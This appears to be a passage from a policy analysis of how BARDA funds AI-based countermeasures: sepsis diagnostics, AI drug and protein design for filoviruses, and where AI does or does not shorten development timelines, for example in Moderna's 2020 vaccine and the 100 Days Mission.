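| On the market | Sepsis ImmunoScore, from Prenosis | Estimates the risk of sepsis |
| In development | Ad Astra's sepsis test | Looks for signs of sepsis in images of blood cells |
| In development | Prenosis's platform for severe lung infections | Assesses patients to help guide treatment |
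| Planned for 2027 | Research with tissue chips | Helps find new drugs and new uses for existing ones |
| Request for information | Drugs against Ebola and related viruses | Designs drug molecules |

### From a blood sample to a risk score

A host-response test may measure which of the patient's immune genes are active. No single change in the blood is reliable enough to diagnose an infection, so developers use a statistical model to combine many changes.

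TriVerity measures 29 kinds of messenger RNA, which cells make when a gene is active. It then applies logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds the results to get a total, z. It converts z into a probability with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The developers choose the weights that best fit data from earlier patients with known diagnoses.

Suppose z = −1 + 0.8A − 0.6B, where the weights are invented, A is the activity of a gene that responds to bacteria, and B is the activity of a gene that responds to viruses. A patient with A = 3 and B = 1 has a z of 0.8, which means a 69 percent chance of bacterial infection. If A were 1 instead, z would be −0.8 and the chance would be 31 percent.

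Sepsis ImmunoScore uses a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the patient's heart rate is above a certain level, and the model averages the trees' results. Prenosis calibrated the model so that among patients with a predicted risk of 30 percent, about 30 percent should have sepsis.

Researchers usually report the accuracy of such tests as an AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

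### Ad Astra's cell counter

BARDA's *Ushering in a New Era in Ambulatory Care* presents QScout RLD as an example of how AI can bring faster testing to clinics and ambulances. A user puts a drop of blood into a cartridge, where a dye makes the white blood cells glow. A camera photographs them, and an algorithm identifies and counts six types. The result is ready in under three minutes.

The FDA cleared QScout in late 2023 as a cell counter, not as a test for sepsis. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, Ad Astra compared it with a large laboratory analyzer on 396 blood samples from one laboratory and seven patient-care sites. Total white cell counts from the two devices were almost perfectly correlated (0.996), but the correlation was weaker for some rare cells, including 0.69 for the percentage of basophils.

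Ad Astra also tested whether QScout could flag abnormal blood, using 100 normal and 100 abnormal samples. QScout flagged 88 of the abnormal samples and wrongly flagged 14 of the normal ones. Neither study measured how well the device detects sepsis, and abnormal counts have many other causes, including leukemia and allergic reactions.

Ad Astra is now working on early identification of sepsis from the same kind of images. It is also preparing a smaller, more rugged version that can use blood from a finger prick. That version would suit a disaster better than the current one, which needs blood from a vein. When the FDA cleared the test, Ad Astra had shown a cartridge shelf life of only one month, though its study was continuing. That would be too short for a disaster stockpile, though workable for a busy hospital.

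### TriVerity

BARDA helped pay for the development of TriVerity, a test from the California company Inflammatix, years before the FDA cleared it in January 2025. The first contract, awarded when the test was called HostDx, provided $6 million over 14 months and required the company to share the cost, according to MedTech Dive. CLP Magazine's *BARDA Funds HostDx Test Development* put the contract's potential value at $72 million if Inflammatix met certain milestones. Inflammatix (2020) announced another $7.4 million in October 2020.

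*Clinical validation of an AI-based blood testing device for diagnosis and prognosis* (Liesenfeld, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports the study behind the clearance. Inflammatix sponsored the study and employs several of the authors. The researchers enrolled 1,441 adults with suspected infections at 22 emergency departments, all but one in the United States, and got valid results for 1,222. Doctors who had not seen the TriVerity scores later reviewed each patient's records and decided whether the patient had a bacterial or viral infection.

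Among the 729 patients whose diagnoses the reviewers were certain about, TriVerity had an AUROC of 0.83 for bacterial infection and 0.91 for viral infection. Among all 1,222 patients, including the uncertain cases, the figures were 0.76 and 0.83. Some of the drop may come from reviewers' mistakes rather than from the test. But the lower figures are closer to what a doctor should expect, because emergency departments also treat patients who are hard to diagnose.

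TriVerity sorts its scores into five bands, from "very low" to "very high". Of the patients in the top band for bacterial infection, 93 percent had one. In the bottom band, 12 percent did, which is high for a result meant to help rule infection out. One reason is that 63 percent of the patients with clear diagnoses had bacterial infections. If only 20 percent of a clinic's patients had them, a "very low" score would mean a risk of about 2 percent, but a "very high" score would mean a risk of only about 67 percent. Doctors would need to know how common bacterial infections are among their own patients to interpret either result.

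TriVerity might also reduce unnecessary antibiotic use. Liesenfeld and colleagues identified 103 patients who received antibiotics on the first day but did not have a bacterial infection, and 62 of them had low or very low scores. Another 33 patients had a bacterial infection but did not receive antibiotics that day. The researchers argue that TriVerity could have helped in 24 of these cases, but ten of those patients had only a moderate score, which might not have changed the doctor's decision. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and nobody treated patients according to the scores.

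The most interesting result for biodefense is that TriVerity also worked in patients with COVID-19, which suggests that it could help doctors recognize a viral infection before a test for that virus exists. However, about 95 percent of the viral infections in the study were respiratory, and the viral scores were noticeably lower for some common cold viruses than for influenza. The study therefore provides little evidence of how the test would perform with Ebola or an engineered virus that affected the body in an unusual way.

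### Sepsis ImmunoScore

Prenosis, a Chicago company, built Sepsis ImmunoScore, which uses up to 22 measurements. Hospitals already collect most of these, such as blood pressure, temperature and kidney function. A doctor orders the score when a patient may have a serious infection. It places the patient in one of four categories based on their risk of sepsis within 24 hours.

BARDA first contracted with Prenosis after the company had built its test. Prenosis (2023) announced that the money would pay for a study at three hospitals of whether the score helped doctors make decisions and improved patients' outcomes. In 2024, the test became the first AI diagnostic for sepsis authorized by the FDA. BARDA probably deserves less credit for this authorization than for TriVerity's clearance, because it joined the project late.

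*The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* (Watson, Updike and colleagues, June 2026) is the largest comparison of the score with older methods, covering 6,027 cases from seven US hospitals. The lead author and several co-authors work for Prenosis. None of the patients had contributed data to the model's training, which makes the test of its accuracy much fairer.

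| Test and outcome | Patients | AUROC | Best older measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriVerity: bacterial infection | 729 | 0.83 | 0.76 (white cell count) |
| TriVerity: need for intensive care | 1,120 | 0.78 | 0.76 (lactate) |
| ImmunoScore: sepsis | 6,027 | 0.82 | 0.72 (SOFA score) |
| ImmunoScore: death in hospital | 6,027 | 0.80 | 0.72 (SOFA and NEWS scores) |
| ImmunoScore: admission to intensive care | 5,485 | 0.74 | 0.70 (NEWS score) |

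SOFA and NEWS are checklists that doctors use to judge how ill a patient is. The two AI tests cannot be ranked from these figures, because they predicted different things in different patients.

With an AUROC of 0.82, the test still makes many errors. In the Prenosis study, using the line between medium and high risk as the cutoff, the test detected 77 percent of the patients with sepsis and correctly ruled it out in 71 percent of the others. Among 1,000 similar patients, about 352 would have sepsis, and the test would miss 81 of them. It would also wrongly place 188 patients without sepsis in the upper two risk categories. A doctor could not safely rely on the score alone, and Prenosis does not intend doctors to use it that way.

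The study's definition of sepsis uses some of the same measurements as the model, which could make the model look better than it is. The researchers checked this by instead using hospital diagnosis codes to identify severe sepsis. ImmunoScore's AUROC fell only slightly, to 0.80, while the SOFA score's fell to 0.64. This is good evidence that the overlap does not explain most of ImmunoScore's advantage.

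Accuracy also varied between hospitals, from 0.71 to 0.84. Some earlier AI tools for sepsis did much worse outside the hospitals where their developers built them. Watson and colleagues cite an independent evaluation that found an AUROC of only 0.63 for a widely used warning system from Epic, which makes hospital record software. ImmunoScore has held up better so far, but it needs a similar independent evaluation.

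### Testing whether patients benefit

An accurate score helps a patient only if it changes what the doctor does. The result may arrive too late, or confirm what the doctor already thought. *From sepsis biomarker discovery to regulated in vitro diagnostics*, a 2026 review, lists proof that acting on AI scores improves outcomes as one of the things such tests still need. Liesenfeld et al. and Watson et al. reach much the same conclusion about their own tests. The first trial of TriVerity in ordinary use covered only 60 patients in one emergency department and again measured accuracy (*Early sepsis recognition*).

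BARDA is now paying for a larger trial with Prenosis. HigherGov's *Definitive Contract 75A50125C00016* (2025) lists a fixed-price contract worth $20 million, running from September 2025 to August 2029. BARDA committed all the money at the start, whereas it funds many products in stages. The contract appears to have come through DRIVe's short application, because its description matches host-based diagnostics, area 23, which DRIVe added to the announcement for those applications.

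The contract covers severe lung infections and acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), in which the lungs fill with fluid. According to the Grainger College of Engineering's *Following their North Star*, the award will pay for most of a randomized trial with 800 patients. Chance will decide which patients' doctors use the new tool, so a difference in outcomes would probably be due to the tool.

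Even 800 patients may be too few to show that the tool saves lives. In the study by Watson and colleagues, 6.6 percent of patients died in the hospital. If the trial had the same death rate and the tool prevented one death in five, about 26 of the 400 patients without the tool would die, compared with 21 of the 400 with it. A difference of five deaths could easily be due to chance. Patients with ARDS are much sicker. If 25 percent of them would normally die, the expected numbers would be 100 and 80, a difference still slightly too small to meet the usual standard for statistical significance. The trial has a better chance of detecting a change in something more common than death, such as time spent in intensive care.

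The trial could also help BARDA develop drugs. In a notice copied by FedOps, BARDA sought developers to run Phase 3 trials, the last stage before approval, of drugs meant to keep patients with viral lung infections from developing ARDS. These drugs act on the immune response, which differs from patient to patient. Suppose such a drug lowers the death rate by 10 percentage points in 40 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest. The average benefit across all patients is then only 4 points, and a trial that enrolls all of them needs about six times as many people to detect it as a trial of only those who benefit. A test that identified those patients in advance would make the smaller trial possible, and doctors could later use it to decide who should get the drug.

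### AI and filovirus drugs

On May 18, 2026, BARDA asked companies and researchers how they would use AI to find a drug against filoviruses, the family that includes the Ebola and Marburg viruses. No small-molecule drug (a kind that chemists can synthesize and patients can often take as a pill) has been approved for these viruses. BARDA's *AI-Enabled Discovery of Broad-Spectrum Small-Molecule Inhibitors for Filoviruses* (2026) was a request for information, which an agency uses to learn what companies can do before it decides whether to spend money, and BARDA did not promise any funding.

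The possible project would cover early drug development, from designing molecules with AI to testing the best ones against the viruses in cells and then in small animals. The drug would have to work against the Ebola, Sudan and Marburg viruses. BARDA did not list Bundibugyo virus as a required target, although Congo had confirmed an outbreak of it three days earlier. BARDA also excluded drugs that treat the damage the disease causes, which departs from ASPR's broader plan to treat injuries from biological threats whatever their cause.

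BARDA asked 12 questions and allowed five pages for the answers. One was whether it should choose a single viral protein for all applicants to target or let them decide. Another was how AI could improve nucleoside analogs that are active against filoviruses but are too toxic, too weak or poorly absorbed. These drugs imitate the building blocks of a virus's genetic material and so interfere with copying it.

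Applicants also had to describe the data behind their models and explain how they would predict whether a molecule was safe and whether chemists could make it. BARDA asked how applicants would feed laboratory results back into the model, and how often the model's earlier predictions had been right. It also asked for an example of a drug they had taken from computer design to animal tests, with an estimate of the time and cost.

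These were sensible questions. An AI model can quickly propose thousands of molecules that seem to fit a viral protein, but many will be toxic or impossible to manufacture. A company that has taken a few molecules through animal tests knows much more about these problems than one with only impressive simulations. Tests with live filoviruses also require a laboratory with the highest level of biological containment. A company with a good model may not have access to one, so BARDA asked about partnerships and offered to consider ways of matching companies with each other.

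Responses to the request were due on June 17. No call for proposals appears to have followed, and G2Xchange's copy of the federal listing contains only the original request. BARDA can move much faster when it wants an established product, as it did with the Bundibugyo vaccines.

The SMART Antiviral Prize is further along. Teams do not have to use AI, and judges reward good compounds regardless of how teams found them. That seems better than reserving a program for AI, because BARDA needs a working drug and has no reason to care which method produced it.

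### New uses for old drugs

A drug already on the market has known side effects and a factory that makes it. If it also works against a chemical weapon or radiation, BARDA can skip some of the most expensive steps of drug development. DRIVe's ReDIRECT program looks for such drugs to treat chemical injuries, and they need to work quickly after exposure and be easy to give to large numbers of people.

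ASPR plans to combine AI with tissue chips in this search. A tissue chip is a small device that contains living human cells and mimics part of an organ, such as the lining of the lung. In its 2027 budget request, ASPR proposes using both tools to find new or existing drugs against sulfur mustard, chlorine, cyanide, radiation and viruses.

One way to do this is to expose a lung chip to chlorine and record which genes become more or less active. A computer model can then search data on thousands of known drugs for those that change the same genes' activity in the opposite direction. Researchers test the most promising drugs on the chip and use the results to improve the model's next predictions. The chip is useful because researchers cannot deliberately expose volunteers to chlorine gas, and animal lungs may respond differently from human ones.

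BARDA has spent far more visibly on the chips than on the AI. In 2023 it signed a five-year agreement worth up to $90.5 million with Draper, a Massachusetts engineering organization, which is developing chips to study the effects of COVID-19 and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents, and to evaluate possible treatments. Battelle, a research organization in Ohio, received $6.1 million for lung and airway chips (Battelle, 2023). BARDA also hired Harvard's Wyss Institute to study radiation injury with its chips and look for drugs that protect against it (Boettner, *Wyss Institute at Harvard University wins BARDA contract*).

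A lung chip cannot show that a drug damages the liver, or that too little of a swallowed dose reaches the lungs. The FDA's Animal Rule still requires animal studies, so for now the main use of chips and AI is to choose which drugs to test in animals.

### Vaccines

AI has a much smaller place in BARDA's vaccine plans. The 2027 request describes vaccines built on platforms that developers can adapt to new threats, but does not identify any as designed with AI. In that chapter, ASPR mentions AI only once, when discussing tissue chips.

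BARDA's request for Bundibugyo vaccines left little for AI to design because it required the technology used in the existing Ebola vaccine. EverGlade, a consulting firm that advises applicants, concluded in *RRPV Announces Upcoming BundiVx Opportunity for Bundibugyo Ebola Countermeasures* that BARDA was favoring organizations that could move quickly with proven methods.

Choosing a familiar vaccine and an experienced factory was reasonable during an outbreak, because the vaccine would need fewer new safety studies and the factory could start sooner. An AI-designed vaccine would make more sense between outbreaks, when developers would have time to test, for example, a viral protein redesigned to protect against several filoviruses at once. BARDA's planned program for new vaccine platforms could fund such work if developers proposed it.

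### How much BARDA spends on AI

ASPR's budget does not list BARDA's spending on AI separately, though the 2027 request gives a total for BARDA's advanced development and a separate figure for Disease X. BARDA generally classifies contracts by product type. For example, the record of Prenosis's award lists it under host-based diagnostics.

The total funding from individual awards depends on what counts as AI. The two announced Inflammatix payments and one Prenosis contract come to $33.4 million. Adding the Draper and Battelle awards for tissue chips and the full $150 million antiviral prize brings the total to $280 million, but much of that will pay for laboratory work that involves no AI. Both totals leave out another Prenosis contract, from 2023, because the company did not announce its value.

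ASPR could fix this by asking companies to report how much of each award pays for developing or running AI models. The figure would be approximate, since a chemist may split the day between AI models and lab work. But Congress could at least see whether BARDA's spending on AI was rising and compare it with the results.

### What other funders already cover

BARDA is one of several public funders behind the AI tests. The Defense Department supported Prenosis first, and the largest sums came later.

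| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department, 2021 | Prenosis | Up to $4.3 million | Earlier detection of sepsis in service members |
| NIH, 2023 | Prenosis | $4.8 million | Research with its AI platform |
| BARDA, 2025 | Prenosis | $20 million | Mainly a randomized trial |
| Investors, announced 2026 | Prenosis | $20 million | Bringing its sepsis test to hospitals |
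| BARDA, first two awards | Inflammatix | $13.4 million | Developing the test that became TriVerity |

The first two figures come from Pennic (2021), *Dept. of Defense Awards Prenosis $4.3M Contract for Early Sepsis Detection*, and Pennic (2023), *Prenosis Awarded $4.8M in NIH Grants to Enable Precision Medicine for Sepsis*. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, features Inflammatix's sepsis test in its *Inflammatix Inc Success Report*.

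Companies also have good commercial reasons to develop these tests. Sepsis leads to about 1.7 million adult hospitalizations a year in the United States, and hospitals will pay for a test that helps them treat it. Pennic (2026) reported in *Prenosis Secures $40M to Build the Precision Medicine Network for Critical Care* that Prenosis raised as much from investors as it received from BARDA in 2025. The case for spending public money on these tests is therefore weaker than it is for a smallpox drug.

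Some of the investors' money may have been public. One investor was GHIC, the nonprofit that uses BARDA's money to buy shares in companies. GHIC also has funds from other sources, and it is not clear which it used. If it used the fund it runs with BARDA, BARDA was funding Prenosis in two ways, and the investment is weaker evidence that the company could have managed without BARDA's support.

BARDA's $20 million probably makes the most difference by paying for the randomized trial. Prenosis can already sell its test, and disappointing results could make it harder to sell, so the company and its investors have little reason to run a trial quickly. The public has more to gain from learning whether the test helps patients. If it does not, hospitals can stop paying for it and BARDA can support something else.

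Early drug discovery is more crowded, because NIH has traditionally paid for it and many universities and companies already use AI to look for antivirals. BARDA can still help by steering them toward filoviruses, which most drug companies would otherwise ignore. But a filovirus program would mostly pay for work that NIH could also fund, and it would put BARDA in charge of a stage where it has less experience.

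ASPR claims in its budget request that no other federal agency covers the late-stage development countermeasures need for approval. That is too strong for products with ordinary customers, because drug companies routinely pay for late trials of medicines they expect to sell. The Defense Department also has reasons to develop protection for troops. The claim is much more convincing for a civilian filovirus drug, which would need animal studies under strict containment, a large safety trial and a factory before it had any regular buyers. BARDA can pay for this work and then buy the first supply through Project BioShield.

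If AI produces five good filovirus drugs but BARDA can afford to take only one through late development, the country has a better choice of drug but still gets only one. BARDA should therefore know where the money for the later trials will come from before it pays for AI discovery.

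## Where AI shortens countermeasure development and where it does not

A new medicine usually takes 10 to 15 years from the choice of a biological target to approval. Clinical development, the human trials stage, takes a median of 8.3 years, according to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, a review of AI methods for drug design. So far AI has mainly sped up the work before those trials.

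Suppose a project would take ten years without AI (all numbers here are invented). AI halves discovery time and cuts a third from preclinical work, the laboratory and animal tests that come before the first human trial.

| Stage | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 2 years | 1 year |
| Preclinical work | 1.5 years | 1 year |
| Human trials, manufacturing and FDA review | 6.5 years | 6.5 years |
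| Total | 10 years | 8.5 years |

The project is 15 percent shorter. Even if AI cut the first two stages to nothing, the other 6.5 years would remain.

AI could also help by producing better candidates. If one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval, a funder should expect to pay for ten candidates per approved drug. If AI doubled the success rate to 20 percent, the funder would need to pay for only five. At $60 million per candidate, the expected cost of an approved drug would fall from $600 million to $300 million. BARDA could then get twice as many countermeasures from the same budget. Except during an outbreak, that would probably be worth more than getting each one 18 months sooner.

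### Choosing a target

A drug's target is usually a protein that the drug blocks or activates. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses generative AI, relied on its software to identify the target for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. The software searched molecular data from patients' tissue and selected an enzyme called TNIK. The company then used AI to design a molecule that blocks it. Getting from target to optimized compound took about 18 months, compared with a typical four to five years, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, a 2026 review. This compares one successful project with an industry average, so it may overstate the time usually saved.

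AI is less useful for choosing the target of most countermeasures, because scientists often already know it. An Ebola vaccine, for example, directs the immune response at the protein on the virus's surface. AI could be more useful in choosing targets for drugs that act on the patient's immune response, such as those meant to prevent acute respiratory distress syndrome, because researchers are still unsure which part of the response to block.

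### Designing a protein or an antigen

General-purpose AI models can now do design work that used to need specialized software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on November 24, 2026, reported that the company's models had designed proteins that bound to five different targets in laboratory tests. Antibodies and some other medicines work by binding to a virus or toxin.

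According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins, and specialized models then supplied their amino-acid sequences and selected which designs to test. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9 percent) bound to their targets. RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, had a 19 percent hit rate in its original paper, but hit rates depend heavily on which targets researchers choose.

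The GPT-6 models did much better when they started from antibodies that already worked. They rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound (70 percent). In a test on fragments of five antibody drugs, 179 of 272 new versions still bound (66 percent). Such redesign could help if a virus mutated and escaped an existing antibody treatment, but the new version would need to bind to the changed virus, which is harder than still binding to the original target.

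A hit rate of 11 percent is already high enough for many purposes. If each design had an independent 11 percent chance of binding, a laboratory that tested 40 would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one that worked. At 19 percent it would need about 22. Testing 18 fewer small proteins saves some money but very little time. (In practice the designs are not independent, and for a difficult target they may all fail.)

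Biohub, a nonprofit research organization, released another protein-design model in May 2026. Its researchers used the model to search for proteins that would bind to five targets in cancer and immunology, and the computer search took days instead of several months. A developer can therefore save months at this stage, which is useful but small relative to a ten-year project.

A protein that sticks to a virus may not stop it from entering cells. It may also break down in the blood within hours, provoke an immune reaction, or clump in the vial. Checking for these problems requires experiments, and most of them take the same time however quickly someone designed the protein.

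Lbachir BenMohamed, an immunologist at the University of California, Irvine, used AI to help design a vaccine against the whole coronavirus family. It aims to activate T cells, which kill infected cells. In CIDRAP's *Artificial intelligence could usher in a new era of vaccine development*, BenMohamed, who is also a vice president of a company working in this field, says the wait for a vaccine could be much shorter in another coronavirus pandemic. The design had yet to enter human trials, and the first planned trial would test a treatment for long COVID. If the treatment succeeded, the researchers could later adapt it into a pandemic vaccine.

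### Laboratory and animal tests

Faster design can leave researchers with more ideas than they can test. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they spent most of that time on more research. But about 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk.

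These are scientists' own estimates, and many of the researchers who ran the survey work for Google, which sells AI. The survey's finding about backlogs is more persuasive because it is less favorable to AI. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) similarly calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

Ideas produced by AI take longer to test in biology than in mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof automatically, so a mathematician can throw out bad ideas almost as fast as AI produces them. Computers can't yet do the same for vaccines, so researchers have to vaccinate monkeys, wait about four weeks for an immune response, infect them and then watch for several more weeks to see whether they survive. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that AI will speed up fields at different rates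 depending on how well each can remove this testing bottleneck.

Testing drugs against the most dangerous viruses requires a laboratory with the highest level of containment, where staff wear air-supplied suits or work through sealed cabinets. Few laboratories have this equipment, and fewer can house infected monkeys. Suppose the available laboratories can run six monkey studies a year, and AI raises the number of promising Ebola drugs from six to 18. Testing them all would take three years, unless developers dropped 12 without testing them in monkeys. AI would help if it could reliably predict which 12 to drop, but adding more candidates would only lengthen the wait for testing.

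Researchers can do some of the early work in ordinary laboratories. For example, they can put the surface protein of Ebola virus on a harmless virus and test whether an antibody blocks it. This eases the laboratory shortage for antibodies and vaccines that act on the surface protein. It helps less with drugs that stop Ebola virus from copying itself, because the harmless virus copies itself differently.

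### Manufacturing

An AI model can predict which version of a protein will stay stable in a vial, or which one cells will produce in large amounts. Using these predictions to choose a design could help a company avoid a failed production process years later. There is much less evidence that AI saves time in manufacturing than in design, partly because few AI-designed medicines have needed large-scale production.

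A company still has to make several batches, show that they match, and show how long the product lasts. Tests at high temperature give an early estimate of shelf life, but confirming that a vaccine keeps for two years takes two years of storage. VaxGen's anthrax vaccine failed because of a stability problem. A model that predicted that problem in 2004 would have helped far more than one that designed the vaccine a year sooner.

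### What the trial record shows

The best-known figures on AI drugs in human trials come from a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen drugs. According to ProMarket, their success rate was 80 to 90 percent in Phase 1, which mainly tests safety in a small group, compared with a historical norm of about half. In Phase 2, the first real test of whether a drug works in patients, their success rate was about 40 percent.

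*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, offers a sensible explanation. Phase 1 tests the molecule, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules that the body tolerates and absorbs. Phase 2 tests whether blocking the chosen target helps patients, which depends on the biology of the disease. AI has not been shown to predict this better than people can.

The high Phase 1 rate may not be due to AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues, who point out that most AI companies have worked on well-studied biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies use the label "AI-discovered" loosely and that much of the data comes from the companies' own announcements. Companies have a reason to announce their successes first.

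Newer figures deal with some of these problems. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) describes a comparison of small drug companies' AI projects with similar projects that didn't use AI. IQVIA, a company that runs clinical trials and sells data on them, checked that each project in the AI group had used AI. Over the latest three years, 75 percent of the AI projects succeeded in Phase 1, well above the rate for the projects without AI. The two groups did about equally well in Phase 2, and too few AI projects had finished Phase 3 to compare.

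Whether AI can double the overall success rate, as in the invented example, depends largely on Phase 2 results. About 7.9 percent of drugs that enter Phase 1 win approval. If AI raised the Phase 1 success rate from 52 percent (about the middle of the usual range) to 75 percent and changed nothing else, 11.4 percent would win approval. If it also raised the Phase 2 rate from 29 to 40 percent, 15.7 percent would win approval, about double the original rate.

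Sources disagree about whether AI has already raised Phase 2 success rates. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites figures from PitchBook, a financial data firm, that put the industry average at 29 percent. Against that average, 40 percent would be a clear improvement, but the two cancer reviews treat about 40 percent as normal. The sample is too small to settle the matter. If it consists of ten Phase 2 trials, 40 percent means four successes, and ten ordinary drugs with a 29 percent success rate would produce at least four successes about a third of the time.

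Many AI companies work on cancer, so their record may be a poor guide to antivirals. Blocking an enzyme that a virus needs to copy itself affects the infection fairly directly. Drugs that adjust the patient's immune response carry more of the risk that has made AI drugs fail in Phase 2, and BARDA is counting on some of these drugs to work against several threats.

Rentosertib, one of two AI-designed drugs that have gone further than most, entered human trials in 2021. In a Phase 2 trial, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 milliliters more air after 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 20.3 milliliters, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*. The result is encouraging, but only 18 patients were in the highest-dose group. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the Phase 3 trial in July, and the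 company dosed the first patient in September. The trial will follow about 320 patients for 52 weeks each.

The lead investigator expects rentosertib's approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. The drug would then reach the market in 2029 or 2030, eight or nine years after its first human trial, which is about normal. AI may have saved three years at the beginning, but there is no sign that it has saved any since.

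Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is closer to approval. Nimbus Therapeutics and the software company Schrödinger used AI to design it to fit an enzyme called TYK2, according to Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*. AJMC (2026) reported that its current owner, Takeda, had positive Phase 3 results and planned in July 2026 to submit them to the FDA. TYK2 was already an established drug target, so zasocitinib is good evidence that AI can help design a molecule but weak evidence that it can pick a target. As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026).

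AI could also shorten trials by speeding up enrollment. Hospitals can use it to search medical records for eligible patients, which now takes staff many hours. Roland reports that slow enrollment helped push total development times in 2025 to their longest in a decade. But AI would help less with the many countermeasures that need only a safety trial in healthy adults, who are much easier to find than patients with a rare cancer. Faster enrollment also wouldn't shorten the follow-up in a trial that measures patients' breathing after 52 weeks.

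### FDA review and the Animal Rule

For most new drugs, the FDA aims to finish its review within ten months of accepting an application, or six months for a priority drug. If AI halved the review time, it would save three to five months. The agency has published draft guidance on how companies may use AI to support an application. A company that relies on a model to choose a dose, for example, has to show that the model is credible for that purpose.

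Drugs that rely on the Animal Rule, as TPOXX did, skip the large human efficacy trials that take up much of an ordinary drug's development. But a lack of suitable animals or high-containment laboratories can hold up their approval. AI can help estimate a human dose from animal data, but the animal studies are still needed.

The FDA is trying to reduce animal testing. A law passed in December 2022 made clear that companies may use other methods, such as tissue chips and computer models, to support starting human trials. In April 2025 the agency published a plan to make animal safety studies the exception within three to five years, beginning with antibodies. Safety studies of antibodies in monkeys can last six months, so a developer of an antibody against Marburg virus might save some time and free up monkeys for other work.

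The FDA's new policy mainly concerns safety, and the Animal Rule still requires animal evidence that a product works. The policy will therefore leave the slowest step largely unchanged for threats that nobody can study in people.

### From sequence to vaccine in 2020

In an emergency, governments can compress almost every stage of development. The history of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows which stages took the time.

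| Date in 2020 | Days since the sequence | Step |
|---|---|---|
| January 10 | 0 | Scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence |
| January 13 | 3 | NIH and Moderna settle the vaccine's design |
| February 7 | 28 | Moderna finishes the first batch for human trials |
| March 16 | 66 | The first volunteer receives a dose |
| July 27 | 199 | The Phase 3 trial begins |
| November 16 | 311 | Moderna announces early Phase 3 results |
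| November 30 | 325 | Moderna applies for emergency use authorization |
| December 18 | 343 | The FDA authorizes the vaccine |

The design took three days. Even if AI had done it in an hour, the vaccine would still have taken 340 days. The design went quickly because the researchers had already studied the related virus that causes MERS. They knew which protein to use and how to change it so that it kept the right shape.

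The trials took nine months, from March to December, and included several waits that more computing power would not have shortened. In the Phase 3 trial, about 30,000 volunteers received two doses of vaccine or placebo four weeks apart, and researchers counted infections only from two weeks after the second dose. They then had to wait for enough volunteers to fall ill, which depended on the spread of the virus. The first analysis covered 95 cases, of which 90 were in the placebo group. The FDA also wanted at least two months of safety data after the last dose for half or more of the volunteers.

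### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021, CEPI proposed that the world should be able to have a vaccine ready for initial authorization and large-scale production within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. The Group of Seven backed the goal that June and extended it to tests and treatments. In 2020, 100 days from the publication of the coronavirus's genetic sequence ended on April 19, when Moderna's first trial of its COVID-19 vaccine had been running for about five weeks.

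No developer could fit a trial like Moderna's into 100 days. The plan is to do most of the work before an outbreak:

- **Prototype vaccines.** Developers test a vaccine against at least one member of each dangerous virus family, so that they already know a suitable antigen, dose and likely side effects.
- **Markers of protection.** Researchers find out what level of antibodies, or other immune response, predicts that a person is protected. A small trial can then measure the response in weeks.
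- **Trial sites.** Hospitals and ethics committees approve a trial plan in advance and fill in the name of the virus later.
- **Factories.** Manufacturers keep a proven process running that needs only a new genetic sequence.
- **Agreement with regulators.** The FDA and its counterparts decide beforehand how much evidence they will accept from earlier vaccines of the same type.

AI can help most with the first two of these. It can help choose antigens that cover a whole virus family and find patterns in immune data that predict protection. Researchers have to do this work and test it years before the outbreak.

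A vaccine authorized at 100 days would come with less evidence than the COVID-19 vaccines had. If the marker used to predict protection was wrong, health workers might rely on a vaccine that did not protect them. Governments could limit this risk by giving the first doses to people in the most danger and measuring how well they were protected. Such early use would be easier to justify for a virus that kills a third of the people it infects than for one that kills one in a thousand.

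### Bundibugyo and Sudan viruses

The Bundibugyo outbreak in Congo is a good test of this kind of preparation because scientists had known about the virus since identifying it in Uganda in 2007. By 2013 researchers had protected monkeys with experimental vaccines that used the same technology as the licensed Ebola vaccine. They had a workable design, but no Bundibugyo vaccine had entered human trials when Congo confirmed the outbreak on May 15, 2026.

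The hundredth day after that date was August 23. BARDA moved quickly by its own standards, but it planned for vaccine work to begin only by day 138. AI could have done little to shorten that work, because BARDA wanted a familiar vaccine with one part replaced.

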